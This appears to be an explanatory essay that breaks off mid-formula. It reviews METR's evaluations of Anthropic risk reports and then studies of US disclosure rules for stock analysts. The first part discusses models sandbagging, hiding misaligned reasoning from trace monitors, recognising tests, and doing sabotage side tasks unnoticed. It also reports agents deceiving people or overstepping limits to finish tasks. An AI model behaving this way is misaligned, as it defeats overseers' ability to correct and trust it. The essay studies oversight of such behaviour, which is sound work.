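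METR then asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a method it had first used with OpenAI for GPT-5. The checklist is a set of assumptions that the evaluator needs to make about a model but can't easily test. For each one, the developer states whether it can confirm the assumption and briefly explains why. The assumptions included these:

- Nobody trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability METR was assessing.
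- The model has no surprising feature that METR doesn't know about, such as a scratchpad shared by many copies.
- It doesn't do an especially large amount of computation between one visible piece of text and the next.
- Its reasoning traces are unaltered, and training did not directly penalize it for writing about deception or other misbehavior.
- Nobody saw the model sandbagging at any point in training, and Anthropic ran monitoring that should have caught it.
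- METR's access is good enough to bring out roughly the best performance that the company has seen.

An employee with the right records could answer most of these in an afternoon, while an outsider might test the model for months and still be unsure. The checklist also makes it harder to leave things out. A company could omit a shared scratchpad from its report without writing anything false, but it couldn't truthfully confirm the second assumption. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

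Anthropic corrected one of its answers after METR asked for details. It had first reported that training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning traces. When it investigated further, it found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and it revised parts of its report.

This is the clearest case in METR's reviews of an evaluator's questions correcting a factual error. To find the error, METR had to ask Anthropic how it knew its checklist answer was correct. Reading more traces probably wouldn't have revealed it, since a model that has learned to hide suspicious thoughts can write the same text as a model without them. A signed promise to be honest wouldn't have helped either, because Anthropic apparently didn't know the right answer when it filled in the checklist.

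The correction mattered for Anthropic's second claim. METR mostly agreed that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but thought hiding a bad goal might not be a complex task. Training could make hiding the goal intuitive, so the model would never need to write down a plan to deceive anyone. This seemed especially likely if training had pushed the model to keep misaligned reasoning out of its traces, and Anthropic said it had, to a limited extent. The model might also recognize a test without writing that down, which would make its good behavior in Anthropic's tests weaker evidence.

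These doubts slightly lowered METR's confidence in the overall conclusion. It still judged the risk low, mainly because Opus 4 had very limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for concern. Evaluators can't rely on limited abilities for long, since each new model is more capable.

METR also tried to check Anthropic's checklist answers by asking to interview employees who hadn't seen them, so that their accounts would be independent. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact the volunteers and other employees privately. METR had completed only one of these interviews by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist.

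One interview is very little evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that any given employee knows about a false answer and mentions it. If the interviews are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ employees will reveal it is

$$1-(1-0.1)^n$$

which is 10% for one interview and 79% for fifteen. Real interviews would do worse if the employees all came from one team or shared the same mistaken belief.

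METR couldn't directly verify some of Anthropic's answers, such as its estimates of how much "effective compute" had grown between models, though Anthropic explained how it made them. Effective compute is the computing power that an unchanged training method would have needed to reach the same performance. The lack of verification mattered because METR used redacted information about the differences between models when it agreed that the verdict also covered Opus 4.1.

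The exchange also made Anthropic's report a more accurate public account of the evidence, though it did not make the model safer. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more of the original ones than the difference between the totals.

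### Private answers that cut both ways

Access to Anthropic's private information had mixed effects on METR's assessment of Opus 4.6. More leniency might have been expected, since a company knows which facts support its case. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR marked many of the places where private answers had affected its judgment.

Anthropic used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. METR originally considered the report's account of this scan a significant problem, but downgraded the problem to minor after Anthropic shared more about the results and how people had checked them. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Staff had done a basic review of those tasks, which removed much of METR's remaining doubt.

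Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have developed dangerous goals because it was similar enough to Opus 4.5. METR decided that the models were too different for Opus 4.5's behavior to offer strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It based this on what it had learned privately about changes in scale and training, and on its own measurements, which were very uncertain.

A third disclosure made METR slightly less worried about one of Opus 4.6's abilities, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. The model had done worryingly well on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower.

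An evaluator who saw only the public report would have got all three points somewhat wrong, and in different directions. But METR wrote that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions, and its main objections concerned evidence that Anthropic didn't have and so couldn't share. METR wanted a deeper study of whether the model behaved well because it recognized tests, and stronger evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own.

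The public record mattered more than the private documents and staff interviews. By the time of the review, customers had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR would have been less confident without that track record.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's next review, in May 2026, covered a different danger from Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that the model was far from able to automate research, relying mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

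The private documents made this survey look much weaker. Anthropic gave METR the questions, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same option as one who put it at 45%, so sixteen such answers can't show that the risk is very low. The wording may also have influenced the answers, because the question was in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

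Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic had disclosed this publicly and said that these employees had misread the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It had sent follow-up messages to the people whose answers implied more risk, which could only lower the overall risk estimate. METR received summaries of these conversations, but not the conversations themselves, and saw no reason to think that anyone had faced strong pressure.

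Anthropic then revealed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had nevertheless reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR objected to this in its original review but later dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. An outsider with only the public documents couldn't have found the mistake.

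Anthropic shared other private material that supported its conclusion: an analysis of how staff used the model, the model's scores on a composite of many benchmarks, and examples of its mistakes. METR considered this meaningful additional evidence that the risk was low, but not enough to convince it that the risk was *very* low. METR accepted the stronger claim because its own tests also supported it and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating any dangerous field of research.

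In both the March and May reviews, METR relied heavily on what had happened after release. This is reasonable, but it limits how useful such reviews can be, because evidence from public use comes too late for the decision to release a model and doesn't exist for a model that the company uses only internally. In those cases reviewers have to rely entirely on private evidence, and METR had just found that Anthropic's private evidence on automated research wasn't strong enough on its own.

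### What internal models and facts about their design added

The *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR also published in May, dealt with this problem more directly because METR could test four companies' internal models and read their raw reasoning traces. METR used its own tests, public sources and the companies' disclosures about their monitoring to judge whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity for a rogue deployment.

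In its progress report for March to June, METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it state a limit on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". However, METR is judging its own work, and access may not explain all of the improvement, because METR also widened its analysis and ran more tests.

Some of the information clearly filled a gap in METR's case. METR argued in part that companies could catch a dangerous plan by monitoring reasoning traces, which works only if a model has to write down its reasoning on hard problems. Information about the models' architecture showed that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out a long chain of reasoning steps without a trace. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR also tested how well models performed without written reasoning.

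The companies also told METR about incidents in which agents had misbehaved. METR combined these with public reports and with cheating in its own tests. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The lack of known cases is more informative when companies share private incident reports, because they have far more chances than outsiders to see their internal agents misbehave. It still depends on companies noticing incidents and reporting them.

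Facts about a model's design also go out of date. METR's conclusion applied to February and March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve much longer mathematics problems without written reasoning than its predecessor could. An evaluator would need to ask about architecture again for each new model.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

Access didn't grow steadily after that. In September, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own in which it could see the model's reasoning. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly brief review of misalignment risk only on Anthropic's internal report.

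METR had access to much more company information for the November assessment. Its list of what it received, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used for each, scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR also interviewed relevant staff and saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. But METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got to try them, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In that respect it had less access than in the spring.

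#### The public and private versions of one report

In August, Anthropic published a risk report and gave METR a fuller private version. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

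According to Brinsa, METR worked out from the private version that one leading indicator put the acceleration at 1.97, and thought the public would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two". The criticism is fair even if the public sentence was true, because readers couldn't tell from it whether the acceleration was 1.2 or 1.97. A year of work produces a little over 14 months of progress at the old pace if the acceleration is 1.2, and almost 24 months if it is 1.97.

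In this case, the evaluator learned something from access that no test of a released model could have shown. Anthropic's files already contained the uncertainty, but the public version omitted it.

#### How METR got to "about twice"

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The acceleration is the ratio of two growth rates:

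$$A=\frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before October 2025}}$$

Bot Mutiny and Brinsa both report METR's result as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include or how it modeled task difficulty. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

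The acceleration ratio depends heavily on the earlier growth rate. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. But if the earlier period was unusually slow and Anthropic's normal pace was 12 points a year, the ratio would be about 1.6. Brinsa notes that METR considered this possibility. When METR included models from all developers, it got a ratio of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

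This explains why METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. METR also based its judgment of "about twice" partly on private evidence it couldn't publish, and the team wasn't unanimous. METR adds that Anthropic's own researchers had significant uncertainty about the evidence, so the company had no file that already contained the answer.

#### Did the private data change the answer?

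The scores of unreleased models probably changed the interpretation of recent progress. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, when Anthropic announced Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models' scores kept rising faster than the old trend, which makes that argument hard to defend and a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz puts the change in the estimate at about 1.7 to 1.9, which is small compared with the uncertainty. The change in interpretation matters more, because a single jump and a lasting acceleration lead to very different forecasts for 2027.

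Anthropic also told METR when most employees first got access to each model. Brinsa considers this one of the most useful facts in the assessment, because it let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. A model can help build its successor months before outsiders know the model exists.

Mowshowitz doubts that the findings should have surprised anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that AI was speeding up their research, and six weeks earlier an Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. On this view, outsiders could have reached nearly the same conclusion by believing the companies. But a company's claims about its own speed could be marketing, and people who followed the subject closely had not simply accepted them. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher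 Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An independent look at the data gave such people a reason to change their minds.

METR found that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Of the reviews' findings, this comes closest to showing that access changed a conclusion, but METR hasn't published what it would have concluded from the public report alone.

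### What employees can explain

A graph can show that progress sped up, and interviews with staff can suggest why. In one interview that Brinsa describes, an Anthropic researcher recalled that some experiments were never run because coding a single idea could take a day or two, and said that staff now tested many more ideas with AI help. Another researcher thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup.

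These accounts point to different causes, which would leave different evidence. If hiring explains the acceleration, it should roughly follow the number of researchers. If cheaper experiments explain it, the company should be running many more experiments per person. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had data on headcount and AI use, so it could check the accounts against records. METR could confidently rule out faster growth in computing power for training, a popular explanation. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI, but called that figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

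That guess also matters for the August statement, which was about the effect of AI alone. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone accounted for an acceleration of about 1.7, which is below two. This calculation is rough, partly because AI was already helping before October 2025, but it means METR's November estimate doesn't prove the August statement false.

Interviews also help evaluators find and interpret documents. Evaluators can't request a spreadsheet they don't know exists, and they can't learn much from a list of training metrics without knowing which ones the researchers trust. Anthropic gave METR time with people who could explain the numbers. They could also describe developments too recent to appear in any benchmark. Researchers told METR that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but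 that they had seen "signs of life".

An employee can also contradict the company's account. To find such contradictions, the evaluator has to choose whom to interview and ask about specific facts, preferably before the employee has seen the official answer. As written, METR's 2025 procedure met these conditions fairly well, but the interviewees were volunteers, who may be more comfortable with their employer's position than colleagues who didn't volunteer.

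### Where testimony fails

Employees are much less reliable when they estimate how much AI has helped them. Anthropic staff who voted by emoji in informal Slack polls reported, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

The figure isn't necessarily inconsistent with a company that is improving its models only twice as fast. If AI speeds up a share $a$ of the work by a factor of $k$ and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by

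$$S=\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/k}$$

With $k=12$ and $a=0.55$, the whole process speeds up by a factor of about 2. The other 45% might be time spent waiting for training runs to finish. If AI sped up 90% of the process by the same factor, the overall speedup would be 5.7. So even if an employee accurately reports their own speed, an evaluator can infer little about the company's pace without also knowing what the work has to wait for.

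The answers probably aren't accurate, either. In METR's 2025 trial with experienced programmers, participants thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually taken 19% longer. METR cited its experience with such trials when it doubted Anthropic's survey of 16 employees.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. In a survey by METR (2026), AI users reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. An evaluator could therefore report "3 times" or "1.4 times" from the same people, depending on which question they were asked. METR saw tentative reasons to think even the lower figures might be too high.

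Evaluators can't correct for this by applying a standard discount from the 2025 trial. In a February update on that line of research, METR (2026) reported that 30–50% of the developers had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment was therefore missing tasks on which AI probably helped most, so its new estimate of the productivity gain was likely too low. As people become unwilling to work without AI, it gets harder to test experimentally whether their impressions are right.

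Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded to an earlier, smaller figure from Anthropic's staff. It asked the company to define exactly what it was measuring and suggested that, ideally, a third party should survey or interview employees, managers and leaders. An outside interviewer could avoid the leading questions and selective follow-ups that weakened the survey of 16. But employees who misjudge the effect of AI will misjudge it just as badly in an interview with METR.

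Evaluators can get more out of an interview by asking for facts that the company's logs can confirm. For example, they can ask staff how many experiments they ran last month and how many in the same month last year, rather than how much faster they are, which invites a guess. The training-pressure error was found in this way, when METR followed a general assurance with a request for details and somebody at Anthropic checked.

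Outsiders can't check some important answers against any record. In 2025 METR asked whether any employee had raised a formal concern about the sabotage report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of violations of its safety policy related to sabotage risks. METR couldn't search the company's files to confirm this, and an employee who had never heard of a complaint couldn't rule one out.

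## What happened to analysts' accuracy when private briefings were banned?

METR has gained access to much of Anthropic's private information, but nobody can check its risk estimates against the truth. Stock analysts, by contrast, lost most of their private briefings from companies under a US rule in October 2000, and within months anyone could see how accurate their next forecasts were.

These were "sell-side" analysts, who work for banks and brokerages and advise clients on which shares to buy. They also forecast each company's quarterly earnings per share, which is its profit divided by its number of shares. The average or median forecast for a company is called the consensus, and regularly meeting or beating it tends to raise the company's share price.

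Companies therefore had a reason to steer the forecasts. An executive could tell an analyst in private that a forecast looked a little high, and the analyst would lower it to a number the company could beat. According to Agrawal and Chadha (2002), in *Who is Afraid of Reg FD?*, managers preferred to do this privately because they could be more candid, with less fear of lawsuits or of sensitive news reaching competitors and trade unions. Analysts liked private guidance because it made their forecasts more accurate. In a 2001 survey the paper cites, 80% of sell-side analysts said they had regularly requested and received earnings guidance.

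### What the rule forbids

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, proposed Regulation FD in December 1999. The SEC received nearly 6,000 comment letters, most from individual investors who supported the rule. Brokerages, analysts and companies lobbied hard against it.

Under the SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), a listed company that deliberately gives important non-public information to analysts, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it must publish the information at the same time. If an executive reveals such information by accident, the company generally has 24 hours to publish it. An executive who privately tells an analyst, or even hints, that earnings will be higher than, lower than or the same as forecast has probably broken the rule.

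Private meetings are still legal. A company may give an analyst minor facts, even if they complete what the SEC calls a "mosaic" of information that leads the analyst to an important conclusion. A company may also share secrets with anyone who expressly agrees to keep them confidential. The original rule also exempted credit-rating agencies if they published their ratings. The version in force in July 2026, in eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, keeps the confidentiality exemption but no longer lists the rating-agency exemption.

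Companies seem to have told analysts less after the rule took effect. In the 2001 survey, 80% of analysts reported a drop in guidance and 7% an increase. Gintschel and Markov's *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD* (2005) found that share prices moved 28% less in response to analysts' forecasts and recommendations, which suggests these contained less news. According to *Is news really news?*, company-specific price movements also became more concentrated on days with public news, in the US and in the EU after it introduced a similar rule.

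### Did forecasts get worse?

Agrawal and Chadha measured the error of each forecast as

$$\text{error}=\frac{|\text{actual earnings per share}-\text{forecast}|}{\text{share price}}$$

The study measured error as the difference between forecast and actual earnings per share, divided by the share price. If an analyst forecasts 50 cents, the company earns 45 cents and a share costs $50, the error is 0.001. For each of the first three quarters after the rule took effect, the study compared earlier and later forecasts separately with forecasts for the same quarter in previous years. Individual analysts' average error was higher after the rule in all six comparisons. In the five where the difference was statistically significant, the increase averaged 68%.

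Agrawal and Chadha then compared each analyst's errors on the same company before and after the rule, adjusting for companies that lost money because losses are harder to forecast. Errors on early forecasts rose by 0.006 of the share price, or 30 cents on a $50 share. That would be a huge increase for an ordinary company, so a small number of troubled companies probably account for much of it. If a company's shares cost $2 and it loses 20 cents a share more than expected, the error is 0.1, which equals the combined error of a hundred 5-cent misses on $50 shares. Errors for the typical company also seem to have changed less, since the median error of the consensus forecast rose in three of the six comparisons and fell in the other three.

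The increase was much greater for companies worth $200 million or less than for larger ones. Agrawal and Chadha found clear increases in technology and consumer services, but no significant change in healthcare, energy, transportation or capital goods.

*Who Is Afraid of Reg FD?* (Agrawal, Chadha and Chen, 2006) repeated the analysis on quarterly forecasts from March 1995 to June 2004 (the dates come from a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site). Individual and consensus forecasts both became less accurate after the rule, especially early forecasts and those for smaller companies. Analysts also disagreed with each other more, and the disagreement grew over time. Early forecasts probably suffered most because analysts have less public evidence about a quarter months before a company reports than they do a few days before, so a private hint could help more.

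*An Examination of the Differential Impact of Regulation FD on Analysts' Forecast Accuracy* (Findlay and Mathew, 2006) also found that accuracy fell overall, using data on about 3,000 analysts.

Mohanram and Sunder (2006), in *How Has Regulation FD Affected the Operations of Financial Analysts?*, reached a different conclusion. According to Kellogg Insight's summary of the study, *Savvy Financial Analysts Adapt to Regulation 'Fair Disclosure'* (2007), accuracy did not worsen. In an earlier article about the same research, Mohanram and Sunder reported that the average error was 6.2 cents per share from November 2000 to June 2001, up from 4.9 cents in the same months a year earlier. But once they controlled for the unexpectedly large falls in earnings during the downturn, Regulation FD had no statistically significant effect on errors.

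### The ban or the downturn?

The rule's timing makes its effects hard to measure. The boom in internet shares had ended earlier in 2000, and a recession began in March 2001. Analysts would probably have made larger errors even if companies had continued to brief them privately.

Agrawal and Chadha give several reasons to think the downturn wasn't the whole explanation. Errors had already increased for the quarter ending in December 2000, before the recession began. In that quarter, profits fell by 10% or more in only one of 11 industries, consumer services, but errors also rose in finance, technology, basic industries and consumer non-durables. When Agrawal and Chadha controlled for companies whose earnings had fallen by at least half, the estimated effect of the rule shrank only slightly.

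The evidence from the December quarter is weaker than it looks, though. Agrawal and Chadha took that quarter's early forecasts from August 10 to October 22, 2000, after the SEC had approved the rule but before it took effect. Errors in these forecasts were already significantly higher, although companies could still legally brief whomever they liked. Some companies may have stopped early, but in a January 2000 survey, 84% of investor relations officers said they wouldn't cut back on meetings in anticipation of the rule. A worsening economy is at least as plausible a cause of this part of the increase.

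Mohanram and Sunder's control has the opposite problem, because it may remove some of the rule's own effect. Companies had used private guidance to prepare analysts for bad news. Without it, the same fall in earnings would surprise analysts more, so controlling for the surprise would partly control for the lost guidance. A real effect can also fail to be statistically significant.

The studies also covered different companies. Kellogg Insight reports that Mohanram and Sunder included only companies with at least four forecasts both before and after the rule, which left out many obscure ones. Agrawal and Chadha found larger increases in error at companies with four or fewer analysts, although the difference was significant only for later forecasts. Both studies could be right if the rule reduced accuracy mainly at companies that few analysts followed.

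Dividing errors by the share price also makes them look larger when prices fall, because a 5-cent miss is twice as large relative to a $25 share as to a $50 one. This probably explains some of the gap in Mohanram and Sunder's early figures, where the average error rose by 27% in cents but by 77% relative to the stock price. Agrawal and Chadha got generally similar results when they divided by expected sales per share instead, so their finding doesn't depend entirely on falling prices.

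A longer sample makes the recession, which ended in November 2001, a less likely explanation, but it also covers other reforms. In 2002 Congress tightened the rules on company accounts, and in 2003 regulators reached a settlement with large investment banks over biased research. Keskek, Myers and colleagues (2017) found in *The Effects of Disclosure and Analyst Regulations* that regulating analysts' reports, as well as disclosure, affected how well analysts' characteristics explain their accuracy.

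A study summarized by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, followed forecasts from October 1993 to September 2013. Accuracy improved shortly after the reforms of the early 2000s but declined significantly over the longer period. The study attributed the decline largely to the quality of companies' financial reports. Because so much else changed over those twenty years, the comparison can't isolate the effect of Regulation FD.

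Taken together, the US studies make it likely that the ban reduced accuracy for small companies and for forecasts made well in advance. They don't reliably show how much accuracy fell, and for large companies the drop may have been close to zero.

### Finding out without being told

Gary Yablon had analyzed shipping companies for more than ten years without visiting the docks at Port Elizabeth, New Jersey, five miles from his Manhattan office. In May 2001, he took 25 clients there by bus, and they learned from executives and dockworkers that shipments were slowing (Colarusso, 2001, *Institutional Investor*).

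Sunder gave Kellogg Insight a similar example. Suppose a retailer used to tell a few analysts its expected sales, but now won't tell anyone because competitors would hear too. An analyst can visit some of the stores, count customers, estimate their spending and combine this with data on national buying trends.

To find out whether analysts in general were doing more of this, Mohanram and Sunder used a 1998 model by Barron, Kim, Lim and Stevens. The model divides what analysts know into information they all share and information each has alone. Errors in shared information push every forecast in the same direction, so they remain in the average, while errors in individual information partly cancel out.

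Let $h$ be the precision of the shared information and $s$ the precision of each analyst's own, where precision is one divided by the average squared error. If analysts weight both kinds correctly and their own errors are independent, the expected squared error of one forecast is

$$\frac{1}{h+s}$$

and that of the average of $n$ forecasts is

$$\frac{h+s/n}{(h+s)^2}$$

Suppose ten analysts start with $h=3$ and $s=1$. The expected squared error is 0.25 for each forecast and 0.19 for the average of all ten. Then suppose the company stops its briefings and the analysts do their own research instead, so that $h=1$ and $s=3$. Each analyst is as accurate as before, but the expected squared error of the average falls to 0.08. The variance of the forecasts also triples, so the greater disagreement that Agrawal and colleagues found after the rule wasn't necessarily a bad sign for investors who look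 at the consensus.

Mohanram and Sunder's early results showed a shift in this direction. Shared information became less precise, analysts' own information became more precise, and the total didn't change significantly. In Kellogg Insight's account of the published study, shared information stayed the same in quality and individual information improved. Either way, analysts seem to have done more of their own research. But none of the US studies found that the consensus became more accurate, so the shift was probably much smaller than in the example, or the downturn hid the benefit.

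The extra research took time. At large brokerages, each analyst followed about one company fewer than before.

### Which analysts lost their advantage

In their early article, Mohanram and Sunder also divided analysts into four groups by their accuracy from 1997 to November 1999, then measured each group's errors in the two later periods. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the share price.

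| Accuracy in 1997–1999 | November 1999 to June 2000 | November 2000 to June 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate quarter | 0.19% | 0.38% |
| Next quarter | 0.22% | 0.38% |
| Next quarter | 0.25% | 0.38% |
| Least accurate quarter | 0.30% | 0.42% |

Before the rule, analysts with better records made smaller errors than other analysts. Afterwards, the two groups' errors were almost indistinguishable. Findlay and Mathew similarly found that analysts who had been relatively accurate got worse, while those who had been relatively inaccurate improved.

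Some of this would have happened without any rule, because analysts who do unusually well one year have often been lucky and tend to be closer to average the next. Mohanram and Sunder partly guarded against this problem by ranking analysts on older data. The ranking still predicted accuracy in the last months before the ban, so it reflected more than luck. By the second period, however, the ranking was a year older, and a volatile economy may have obscured the remaining differences in skill.

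Findlay and Mathew also found that, after Regulation FD, the size of analysts' brokerages and their experience with a company no longer predicted which analysts would be more accurate. Experience could help analysts by teaching them how the business works or by giving them better contacts there. Regulation FD didn't take away their understanding of the business, so the result suggests that contacts had been a large part of the advantage. This is some of the best evidence that private access had made forecasts more accurate, at least for the analysts with the most access.

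The studies disagree about whether "all-star" analysts, chosen by *Institutional Investor* magazine, kept their lead. Mohanram and Sunder's early article reported that they did not. According to Kellogg Insight, the published study found that large brokerages lost their advantage overall, but that their all-stars still made better forecasts because they had developed new sources of information.

### When a court weakened the ban

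By the summer of 2005 the SEC had settled six cases under Regulation FD, and no judge had ruled on the rule's scope. The first test in court was a lawsuit against Siebel Systems, a software company. At two private meetings, Siebel's finance chief had allegedly described its sales prospects more positively than the company had in public. Investors who attended promptly bought shares, and the price rose by 8%.

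In September 2005 a federal judge dismissed the case. The judge found that the private remarks were the same in substance as what Siebel had already published, and that the SEC had placed an unreasonable burden on executives. The SEC brought no further cases under the rule for about four years.

Ali, Durney and colleagues (2025), in *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts*, studied 3,065 stocks for a year before and a year after the ruling. They measured how much share prices moved, up or down, around the publication of analysts' forecasts and recommendations, excluding reports issued just after a company announcement. After the ruling, the remaining reports moved prices by an extra 0.09 percentage points a day. The companies' own announcements moved prices by 0.76 points.

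Several checks suggest that private conversations caused the increase:

- It was larger when analysts mentioned in their reports that they had recently met management.
- It was smaller at companies that regularly disclosed information in public.
- Foreign companies with shares traded in the US, which are exempt from Regulation FD, had no significant increase.
- Ali and colleagues found no similar change when they repeated the test at two other dates, eight months before and after the ruling.

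By this measure, private disclosure returned to about its level before Regulation FD, and the effect faded after the SEC resumed enforcement in 2009. This is stronger evidence that access affects what analysts know than the comparison around October 2000, because the flow of information rose when the threat of enforcement weakened and fell when it returned.

But Ali and colleagues measured price movements, not forecast accuracy, and a mistaken forecast can also move a price. They found that the extra information was more likely to be positive. An analyst who hears mainly good news in private will learn from it but may also become too optimistic.

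Even at its strictest, Regulation FD didn't end private contact. Ali and colleagues cite research showing that the average investor relations officer attends more than 230 private meetings a year, and a 2015 survey in which analysts rated private conversations with management as more useful than their own research. Studies of the rule therefore compare more private access with less, so they can't show how accurate analysts would be with none.

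### The opposite result in Europe

The EU banned selective disclosure under its Market Abuse Directive, which each member country had to put into its own law. In *Anti-Selective Disclosure Regulation and Analyst Forecast Accuracy and Usefulness*, Cowan and Salotti (2020) found that analysts' forecasts became more accurate after a country put the directive into law. The improvement was greater in countries with stricter enforcement and penalties.

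Other explanations are easier to rule out in Europe than in the US, because they would also have to account for why accuracy improved more where enforcement was stricter. In the US, anything else that changed after October 2000 could explain the results. The European test is still imperfect, because the directive also dealt with insider trading and market manipulation, and countries that enforce one law strictly may enforce others strictly too.

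Relatively little of the improvement came from companies voluntarily publishing more information. Analysts may instead have done more of their own research, as they seem to have done in the US. They may also have stopped skewing their forecasts to please managers, since they had less private information to lose. Investors began responding more strongly to the forecasts only after a later EU law, MiFID, improved the enforcement of trading rules.

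In Japan, some analysts used to hold "preview interviews" with companies that were about to announce their results. The securities industry issued guidelines against this in 2016, and a legal rule followed. A research project listed in KAKEN, a Japanese database of publicly funded research, found that companies' earnings forecasts became timelier and more conservative after these changes. The project studied companies' forecasts, so it isn't direct evidence that analysts made smaller errors. But if companies publish better forecasts, analysts have less need for a private preview.

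### Can public disclosure replace a private briefing?

Under Regulation FD, companies could either publish what they used to tell analysts in private or stop telling anyone. Large and small companies chose differently, according to Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2004), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*. The trade newspaper Investment Executive reported their figures. Large companies became almost twice as likely to make voluntary earnings announcements, and the number of analysts following them rose by 7%. Small companies didn't significantly increase their announcements. They lost 17% of their analysts, and errors in forecasts of their earnings grew. Gomes and colleagues conclude that small companies also had to pay more to raise money.

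This fits Agrawal and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell most for smaller companies. It is harder to reconcile with Mohanram and Sunder's finding that analysts moved from heavily followed companies to less followed ones. This may be partly because their sample left out companies with very few forecasts, which are often small.

Analysts' accuracy also depends on what companies publish. In *Is Silence Golden?*, Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal (2006) studied 96 companies that publicly stopped giving quarterly earnings guidance between October 2000 and January 2006. Analysts' forecasts for these companies became less accurate and differed more from one another, even though the companies disclosed more in their earnings press releases. A company's own earnings estimate apparently helps analysts predict earnings more than extra detail about past results does. However, these companies had been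 performing poorly, so their earnings may have become harder to predict anyway.

Private briefings probably made American forecasts more accurate, mainly because companies could tell analysts roughly what number to expect. Companies can publish the same number instead, and at large companies this seems to have replaced much of what analysts lost. Analysts covering small companies more often got neither the briefing nor a public substitute. The European results show a ban doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but they come from a different package of rules and don't show how small American companies could have avoided the loss.

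## Did companies favor friendly analysts, and did the ban stop it?

Before Regulation FD, a company's managers could decide which analysts got private briefings. The briefings helped those analysts forecast better than their rivals, which improved their reputations and job security. In return, analysts could offer favorable reports, which helped support the high share price managers wanted.

A manager who disliked an analyst's report could become less helpful, without the two ever agreeing on a deal. The University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006) lists tactics such as barring the analyst from meetings, not returning phone calls and refusing to answer the analyst's questions on conference calls. An analyst who expected this treatment might hesitate to tell clients to sell.

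### How a biased forecast can be more accurate

Flattery sounds like something that would make forecasts worse. But Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, argued that the forecast with the smallest expected error may be one that is deliberately too optimistic. The expected squared error of a forecast has two parts:

$$E[(F-A)^2]=b^2+v$$

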